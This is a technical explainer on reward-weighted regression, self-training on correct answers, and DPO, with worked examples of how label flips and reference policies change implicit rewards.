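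Adding a positive constant $c$ to every reward adds $c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ to the objective. This term is largest when the new policy equals the old one, so the constant penalises change. Adding one is sometimes unavoidable, because negative rewards have to be shifted upwards before they can serve as weights. If an action's log-probability had a negative weight, the objective would grow without limit as that probability approached zero.

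Many trainers instead make the weights positive by taking the exponential of each return. Štrupl and colleagues point out that this can change the task, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal. The exponential makes the policy favour risk, whereas the square root made it cautious. The policy learns to prefer a 30% chance of 3 to a sure reward of 1, although the gamble's average reward is only 0.9.

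### Where exponential weights come from

Exponential weights do have a justification if the exponent contains the *expected* return. Suppose a trainer wants a high expected reward but also wants to stay close to the old policy $\mu$. In a single state, with $A(a)$ the advantage of an action under $\mu$, the trainer maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)A(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\mu$, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two policies are equal. The number $\beta$, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

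$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $A(a)=\beta\log(\pi^*(a)/\mu(a))+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\mu$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the old policy multiplied by an exponential of the advantage.

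| Opening | Old policy | New policy, $\beta=1$ | New policy, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.029 |
| Work | 0.3 | 0.397 | 0.966 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.004 |

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, built an algorithm on this formula. They begin with a limit on how far the policy may move, and $\beta$ enters as the price of that limit, but in practice they keep it constant. The derivation also takes its states from the old policy, which is a good approximation only while the two policies are close. A neural network can't simply adopt $\pi^*$, so the trainer fits it by supervised learning on recorded actions:

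$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mu}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Because every step is supervised learning, the algorithm can reuse old data. Peng and colleagues store trajectories from many earlier policies, and the penalty is then for moving away from the mixture of those policies.

If the policy is a table with separate entries for each state, subtracting the value from the return makes no difference, because it multiplies all the weights in a state by the same number, which normalising removes. In a network shared across states, the subtraction changes how much each state counts. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the returns are 0 and 1 in one state and 10 and 11 in another. Without the subtraction, the second state's examples would have about 22,000 times the weight of the first's. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the value greatly improved the results.

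In a task with one decision, repeating the procedure from each new policy multiplies the odds each time, so the policy ends up always taking the best action. If $\mu$ stays fixed, the policy stops at $\pi^*$. Training with a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy also ends at $\pi^*$ when a whole response counts as one action. Training on preference pairs is based on the same formula for $\pi^*$.

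### What the fit loses

Two practical steps move the algorithm away from $\pi^*$. The first is estimating an advantage from one sampled return. The average weight is then the average of the exponentials, so the policy again favours gambles. The second is capping the weights, which Peng and colleagues do because very large weights make training unstable. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight on "work" is about 20, and a cap of 5 would lower its new probability from 97% to 88%.

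More is lost when the network can't represent the target policy. Ghosh and colleagues describe each round as finding a better policy and then replacing it with the nearest policy the network can express, which can undo the improvement.

Suppose a small network has to use the same probabilities in two equally common states. In both states the task ends after one action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
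| First state | 2 | 3 |
| Second state | 2 | 0 |

The average reward is 2 for always taking action 1 and 1.5 for always taking action 2. When repeated weighted imitation starts from equal probabilities, the policy it ends at depends on the weights.

| Weight on each action | Final probability of action 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 100% | 2 |
| Reward squared | 0% | 1.5 |
| Exponential of reward | 0% | 1.5 |
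| Exponential of advantage, $\beta=1$ | about 77% | about 1.89 |

The squares add up to 8 for action 1 and 9 for action 2, so each round makes action 2 more likely. Subtracting each state's value helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Raising the temperature can solve it, because the exponential is nearly linear when its argument is small. At $\beta=10$, the policy ends up always taking action 1. If the network could distinguish the states, all four rules would find the best action in each.

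Ghosh and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated task where an agent crosses four rooms to reach a goal and all positions share one set of parameters. Raising the Q-values to the second, third or fourth power sped up learning at first but led to a worse final policy. They recovered the optimal policy either by gradually lowering the power to 1 or by fitting the policy with a different measure of distance. They know of no measure that guarantees this for exponential weights.

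The policy reached also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Weighted imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large if the policy gives a low probability to anything the target does often. The policy therefore spreads out to cover the whole target. If steering left and steering right around a tree are equally good, a policy that outputs a single normal distribution will centre it on the tree. PPO corresponds to the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which favours one peak of the target. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that PPO needs its clipping rule because the policy would otherwise become deterministic too quickly.

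### Training on one's own successes

In work on language models, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Weighting by reward then means discarding the wrong answers and imitating the right ones. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), several self-training methods, including STaR and ReST, work this way, and they are stable because the objective has an upper bound when there are no negative examples.

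Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such training maximises. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Then

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y\ \text{correct}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average supervised step on the model's own correct answers. Training a model to imitate its correct answers is therefore gradient ascent on the logarithm of the success probability $p$, while the plain policy gradient is gradient ascent on $p$ itself. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, GRPO is gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The GRPO result is exact only with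 very large groups and without the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator.

The derivative of each objective is the weight that multiplies $\nabla p$ for a prompt.

| Method | Objective | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitating successes | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

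A prompt with a 10% success rate gets 5 times as much weight under imitation as one with a 50% success rate, and 1.7 times as much under GRPO. But $\nabla p$ also varies with $p$. If a single logit controls success, $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$. At success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the gradient on that logit is then 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 under the policy gradient, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under imitation, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 under GRPO. Of these three success rates, the gradient is largest at 10% under imitation and at 50% under the other two methods.

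Small samples weaken the emphasis on hard prompts. If the trainer draws 8 answers and skips a prompt when all are wrong, a prompt with a 10% success rate is skipped 43% of the time, and its average weight falls from 10 to 5.7. GRPO also gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, except through its penalty term. When exactly one of the 8 is right, all the update's information about success comes from that one answer, and *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) identifies this as a source of noise. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a right answer, no choice of weights will help.

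All three objectives increase with $p$, so they have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. Their optima can differ when improving on one prompt lowers performance on another. Suppose a model can have success rates of either 0.5 and 0.5 on two prompts or 0.9 and 0.2. The second pair has a higher average and a higher value under GRPO's objective, but the first has a higher sum of logarithms. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain probability, though they add that the best choice will depend on the context.

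Imitating successes is equivalent to rewarding each right answer with $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's current success rate. GRPO's normalisation also changes the effective reward, which can change the final policy when there is also a penalty for leaving a reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the exact optimum of one such GRPO iteration is the reference policy times an exponential of the normalised reward. With a reference success rate of 0.5, $\beta=1$ and no constant added to the standard deviation when normalising, the first iteration raises the success rate to 88%. If the reward stayed fixed, the success rate would stay at 88%. But the standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.32, so normalising widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and the second iteration raises the success rate to 96%.

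### Successes from a fixed dataset

These results assume that the model keeps generating new answers. A trainer might instead sample once, keep the right answers and fine-tune on them. One round would be enough if the model could learn every right answer. But suppose the arithmetic model learns which opening to use without getting better at multiplication. Among its correct replies, 45% open with a guess and 55% with working, so it copies those proportions and gets 62% right. Each further round with fresh samples would double the odds that it opens with working, and its accuracy would approach 80%.

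Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shortfall with a lower bound. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy that produced the data. The expected reward of a new policy $\pi$ is an average over that data with each trajectory reweighted by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as long as $\pi$ does nothing that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never does. Since $x\ge 1+\log x$ for every positive $x$,

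$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the supervised objective on the successful trajectories, so fine-tuning on this curated data maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The two sides are equal when $\pi$ is the policy that generated the data, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the gap widens as $\pi$ moves away from it.

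One example has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always does, and the policy that produced the data pulled each equally often. The right lever therefore accounts for twice as many of the successes as the left.

| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
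| 1 | 1 | $-\infty$ |

Fine-tuning maximises the last column, so it stops at 2/3. Going further would raise the reward but make the recorded left pulls less likely, which the supervised loss penalises. The filter has also discarded the failures, which were the only evidence of how often the left lever fails.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe reward-weighted methods as alternating between two ways of raising a lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward. The trainer first changes the data, by sampling from the current policy and reweighting the samples, and then changes the policy, by supervised learning. In reward-weighted regression, the first step makes the bound equal to the true value again, but a trainer with a fixed dataset takes only the second step. This fits the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, in which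 rejection sampling from the current policy came to outperform sampling from the starting model as training went on.

Qin and Springenberg propose imitating fresh sampling by weighting each recorded success by its probability under a recent copy of the policy, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the lever example, right pulls gain weight as the policy comes to favour them, and the policy ends up always pulling right. These ratios can become extremely large or small for long texts, so they limit and smooth the ratios, which loses some of the theoretical benefit.

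The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. The weighted version scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the weighted version scored 64.1% and the ordinary version 60.6%, and on an easier mathematics test they were nearly equal. Gemini had written the solutions, and its probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers used the starting Qwen model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The experiment therefore tests a useful weighting rule more than the bound. In a simulated robot kitchen, ordinary fine-tuning on selected trajectories scored 45.6, sampling them in proportion to their quality scored 58.2, and adding the ratios scored 61.8. The difference between the last two scores is within the variation between runs.

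Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss by the model's probability of the demonstration, also fits this framework. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu and colleagues prove that it maximises a tighter lower bound than ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model gives different demonstrations different probabilities. But the proof applies to one weight per whole response, and a model trained that way barely learned in the original Dynamic Fine-Tuning experiments, so the tighter bound alone can't explain the gains from weighting single tokens.

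The paper's penalty for moving away from the starting model raised Dynamic Fine-Tuning's average mathematics score from 26.04 to 30.50 with 100,000 training examples, but made little difference with 10,000 or 30,000. The penalty doesn't improve fine-tuning in general, since adding it to the ordinary loss lowered the medical score from 33.37 to 30.95 after training on 10,000 examples.

### Can a fixed reward produce a 60/40 policy?

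Supervised training copies a 60/40 split between two demonstrated actions, but a fixed reward alone can't make that split the only optimal policy, whether or not it gives the two actions equal reward.

A fixed reward can do it if the objective also includes a bonus of $\beta$ times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of its randomness. The exponential formula then applies with a uniform old policy, and the optimal probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(a)/\beta}$. For a 60/40 policy the first action has to pay

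$$r(1)-r(2)=\beta\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41\,\beta$$

more than the second. Editing target actions now corresponds to editing a fixed reward. If the trainer relabels 20 of 100 demonstrations so that the split becomes 80/20, the matching difference in reward rises to about $1.39\,\beta$. If all 100 demonstrations show the first action, no finite reward is large enough.

This gives the same final policy through different updates. With $\beta=1$ and the current policy at 90/10, the supervised step on the first logit is −0.3, while the step from the regularised reward is about −0.16. The match also depends on the rest of the objective. Halving $\beta$ without changing the reward would give a policy of about 69/31. If the trainer replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a 90/10 reference policy, the second action would need a reward $1.79\,\beta$ higher than the first to keep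 the same final policy, even though the demonstrators chose it less often.

The construction extends to tasks with many steps. If a trainer gives a reward of $\log\pi_D(a\mid s)$ for each action, where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrators' policy, and adds an entropy bonus with $\beta=1$, then the objective in each state is minus the KL divergence from $\pi_D$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the policy copies the demonstrators. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models, that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Li and colleagues also extracted a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model and trained the model further on it, which improved its scores on instruction-following tests. The gain depended on changing the objective, since a policy that already maximises the regularised objective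 for its own reward can't be improved by more training on that objective. Li and colleagues instead measured each token's reward relative to a baseline and used it in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Changing the update rule can also produce a mixed policy. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a model that receives a reward of 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for writing "party". Ordinary advantage updates keep raising the probability of "wedding" towards 1. The post's alternative subtracts the learner's estimate for the action it took instead of its estimate for the state, so the updates stop once the learner can predict each reward. If both words start out equally likely, the policy settles at about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party", the same policy that an entropy bonus with $\beta=1$ would produce.

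That result holds for a table with a single decision. In a test with a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves, the modified rule avoided a pure strategy, but its results varied between runs and it may have been drifting towards choosing at random. Commenters on the post also questioned whether a mixture is always desirable. If one action saves a life and the other is murder, a trainer wants murder to have zero probability, which no finite reward achieves under an entropy bonus.

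## What reward change does editing a preference label amount to?

Preference labels also imply a reward. If a trainer collects many labels for the same two responses, the share that favours one of them determines the gap between their rewards. Flipping a known fraction of the labels therefore changes the gap by a known amount. If a pair has only one label, the implied gap is infinite, and the effect of flipping it depends on the network and on when training stops.

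### Turning preferences into a supervised loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare pairs of responses, and the trainer fits a separate reward model to their choices. The policy then learns to score well on that model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single stage of supervised training can reach the same optimum.

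Their derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The reference policy takes the place of the old policy, and the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ takes the place of the advantage:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

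$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is a nuisance, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only differences in reward:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

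Substituting the formula for the reward makes $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains only the policy and the reference policy, so a trainer can put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and fit it directly to the recorded choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

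This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. The quantity $\hat r$ is the *implicit reward*.

In the arithmetic example, let the three openings stand for complete responses, with their Q-values as rewards and $\beta=1$. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer working to guessing 60% of the time and working to declining 62% of the time. With enough of these choices as training data, DPO reaches the policy in the third column.

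| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.4 | −0.121 |
| Work | 0.3 | 0.397 | 0.8 | +0.279 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.3 | −0.221 |

The implicit rewards are the true rewards minus 0.521. Preferences can't determine that constant, which may differ for every prompt, so implicit rewards of 0.3 on one question and 0.1 on another don't show which answer is better. The paper proves that if the policy can take any probabilities, every reward function matches some implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, so nothing else is lost.

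The implicit reward also depends on the reference policy. If we measured the same trained policy against a uniform reference, guessing would have the highest implicit reward at +0.28, compared with +0.17 for working and −0.73 for declining. We therefore need to specify both the reference policy and $\beta$ to define a trained policy's implicit reward.

### Credit for single tokens

DPO's derivation treats a response as one action, although a language model writes one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redid it for tokens. They assume that both responses start from the same prompt. At the optimum,

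$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value when the KL penalty counts as a cost. The left side is the implicit reward of one token. The right side is the token's true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. The implicit reward is therefore an optimal advantage, and it determines the true token rewards only up to shaping.

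Suppose the arithmetic replies again earn 1 for a right number, 0 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining, and training can change the probabilities of both the openings and the numbers. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards at the optimum are as follows.

| Reply | Opening | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, right | −0.08 | +0.48 | +0.40 |
| Guess, wrong | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Work, right | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.40 |
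| Work, wrong | +0.26 | −0.86 | −0.60 |
| Decline | −0.30 | | −0.30 |

Each total is the reply's reward minus 0.60. The opening "work" gets positive credit because it makes a correct number more likely, even though people compared only whole replies.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The implicit reward changed much more on the altered tokens than on the others, where it hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples.

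### One flipped label

Let $m=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the margin, the amount by which the implicit reward already favours the preferred response. To reduce the loss, the weights move along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The preferred response thus has coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and the rejected response has coefficient $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. If the trainer flips the label, the two responses swap roles and the margin changes sign, so the originally preferred response gets coefficient $-\beta\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(-m)+\sigma(m)=1$, the flip lowers that response's coefficient by $\beta$ for any $m$.

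| Margin | Coefficient ÷ β, original label | Coefficient ÷ β, flipped label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −1 |

For this one update, flipping the label is the same as editing the rewards of the same two responses in a policy-gradient step, lowering one by $\beta$ and raising the other by $\beta$. The equivalence doesn't extend to later updates, because a fixed reward edit would keep the same coefficient, while the flipped pair's coefficient shrinks as the newly preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other.

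The table also shows why wrong labels matter most late in training. At a margin of 4.6, a correct label has a coefficient of 0.01 and a flipped one has −0.99, so one flipped label cancels 99 correct labels for the same pair.

### Many labels for the same pair

Now suppose that a share $q$ of the labels favours the first response. The pushes balance when $q\,\sigma(-m)=(1-q)\,\sigma(m)$, which gives

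$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If 90% of labels favour the first response, the reward gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.20. If the trainer flips a random 10% of the labels, the share falls to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ and the gap to 1.52. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the new share, $(1-\gamma)q+\gamma/2$, where $q$ is the original share and $\gamma$ is a fraction. Flipping 10% of labels corresponds to $\gamma=0.2$, or replacing 20% of them with coin tosses.

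| Share favouring the first response | Reward gap | Share after 10% flips | Reward gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 |

Randomly flipping labels shrinks large reward gaps much more than small ones, and flipping 10% of them caps every gap at 2.20. An explicit reward model would learn the same gaps if it could fit the same labels exactly.

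The effect on the policy depends on $\beta$, because the policy's odds change by a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and $\beta=1$, the flips reduce the odds from 9 to about 4.6. At $\beta=0.1$, they reduce the odds by a factor of about 900, but the first response is still overwhelmingly likely.

With three or more responses, there may be no reward function that matches the flipped labels. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each reward gap is 2.20, so the gap between A and C should be 4.39, and people should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. After flipping 10% of the labels at random, the implied gaps are 1.52 for A over B and for B over C, which add up to 3.03, but the implied gap for A over C is only 2.09. No single set of rewards gives all three gaps. If the three pairs have equally many labels,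 DPO fits gaps of about 1.28, 1.28 and 2.56. If one pair had more labels, its fitted gap would be closer to the one its labels imply.

### Pairs with a single label

When a pair has only one label, the share is 100% and the formula gives $\log(1/0)$. No finite margin minimises the loss, because the size of its gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, is positive for every $m$, so each further pass over the data widens the gap. The gap widens slowly: if the pair has logits of its own, ten times as many gradient steps add only about 2.3 to a margin that is already large. Flipping the label changes the implied gap from plus infinity to minus infinity, but the learned gap depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and how many weights the pair shares with other pairs.

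Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, since an infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite earlier research finding that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability. A trainer can avoid infinite targets by treating each label as 90% reliable, so that a single label implies a gap of 2.20.

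### Comparing single steps

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, but that gives only one label for a solution with many steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how to build preference pairs from such labels.

Their theorem concerns pairs that share their earlier steps and differ in one step. A fine-tuned policy $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ writes the shared steps and the rejected step. The trainer draws the preferred step according to $\sigma(A^+-A^-)$, where $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the advantages of the preferred and rejected steps. A step's advantage here is how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They prove that DPO on these pairs has the same optimal policy as advantage-weighted regression, which imitates each step with weight $e^{A/\beta}$.

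The DPO derivation explains why. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with advantages as rewards, so a step's implicit reward is its advantage plus a constant, and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\,e^{A/\beta}$. Flipping some of the labels on such a pair therefore amounts to changing the advantages of its two steps.

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions modelled on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on growing amounts of this data. With ordinary fine-tuning, doubling the data reduced the error rate by only about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

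Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on twice as many problems. The gain came largely from these solutions being easier for the model to fit, since training on just one per problem still beat training on the stronger models' solutions. But adding more of them for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it could raise the error rate. A solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and imitation teaches the model that step along with the rest. In one such solution, about a girl saving for a $100 wallet, the model multiplies 100 by 2 for no reason.

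Training on pairs built around single steps did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled eight wrong solutions and had the model try to finish each one from various points. They cut each solution off at the first step from which the model was least likely to recover, and paired the truncated solution with a correct one. Adding pairs built from doubtful steps in correct solutions further reduced errors on MATH.

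These pairs only approximate the theorem's conditions, because the correct solution need not share its earlier steps with the wrong one, and the researchers did not sample the preferred steps with the required probabilities. The results are good evidence for giving credit to individual steps, but a weaker test of the exact equivalence. The eightfold figure counts synthetic problems, not computing time, and completing so many partial solutions takes a lot of computing.

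Training on naive pairs, which compare a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one, didn't improve on the fine-tuned model. Results got worse as the number of problems grew, and tuning $\beta$ couldn't fully prevent this. A naive pair pushes up every step of the correct solution, including useless ones, and pushes down every step of the wrong solution, including sound ones. This is consistent with the token-level theory, because a label on a whole response constrains only the total of the token rewards. Determining how that total divides among the tokens takes many comparisons between overlapping responses.

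### Where DPO and an explicit reward model part

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities and that there are enough comparisons to determine them. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) also assume unlimited data, but they allow each model to be too limited to represent its target. They judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

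| What the models can represent | Better method |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | Equal |
| The true reward but not the optimal policy | RLHF, or equal |
| The optimal policy but not the true reward | DPO, or equal |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model fit this pattern. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak.

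#### Which pairs get labels

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong when the policy is too limited. Three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is the only number it can adjust. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. This policy can favour the first response over the third only by making the second, which is the best, less likely.

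Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and the labels are correct and unlimited in number. These labels imply a gap of 1, which DPO fits by setting $\theta=1/\beta$. At $\beta=10$ the results are approximately as follows.

| | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
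| DPO | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.97 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 1.02 |

DPO has made the best response less likely and lowered the average reward. If the three pairs had the same number of comparisons, DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction, to about −0.043, close to the −0.05 that RLHF gives. So with a limited policy, a trainer can change the implied reward without editing any labels, by choosing which pairs to label.

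Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO always picks the implicit reward that best fits the observed choices, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) also warns, for a broader family of methods, that the policy that fits the preferences best need not be the one closest to the target. As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues add a variable for each training response to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult questions from many subjects. The model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with their method.

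Even when a policy can represent the right answer, it may need more data than a reward model to learn that answer. A token's implicit reward includes $V^*$, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's behaviour over the rest of the response. In a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's squared error shrinks no faster than $d/n$ with $n$ comparisons. A reward model that exploits the small number of relevant features can achieve a squared error of about $(k\log d)/n$.

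#### Responses outside the data

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. If the arithmetic dataset compares only guessing with working, the probabilities 0.443, 0.397 and 0.160 give exactly the same loss as 0.00443, 0.00397 and 0.9916, with which the policy nearly always declines. RLHF's reward model may have no training data on declining either, but its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes and would penalize such a shift. Earlier work therefore argued that DPO needs a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability. The three-response example shows that this isn't sufficient, since its reference policy is uniform.

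The same freedom allows preferred responses to become less likely during training, so long as rejected ones fall further. Rafailov and colleagues show that some decline is to be expected. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative once the policies differ. In the arithmetic example it is −0.02. Trainers often build the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and those are then the responses whose log-probability falls on average.

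The lost probability can move to harmful responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases where training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. This happened when the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair were similar, and filtering out such pairs prevented the shift.

A different problem is that a poor reference policy can leave the trained policy favouring the worse response. Suppose the reference policy favours the worse response by 20 to 1, and the labels imply a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of the better one, with $\beta=1$. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the better response by 9, so it still favours the worse one by 20 to 9. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can take any probabilities, DPO and RLHF both end at 20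 to 9, so the example is better read as a weakness of their shared objective. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference policy is good enough to avoid this outcome.

#### New wordings

An implicit reward can also generalise differently from an explicit reward model trained with the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both kinds chose correctly every time on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always correct, but the implicit ones were correct about 2% of the time, far worse than chance.

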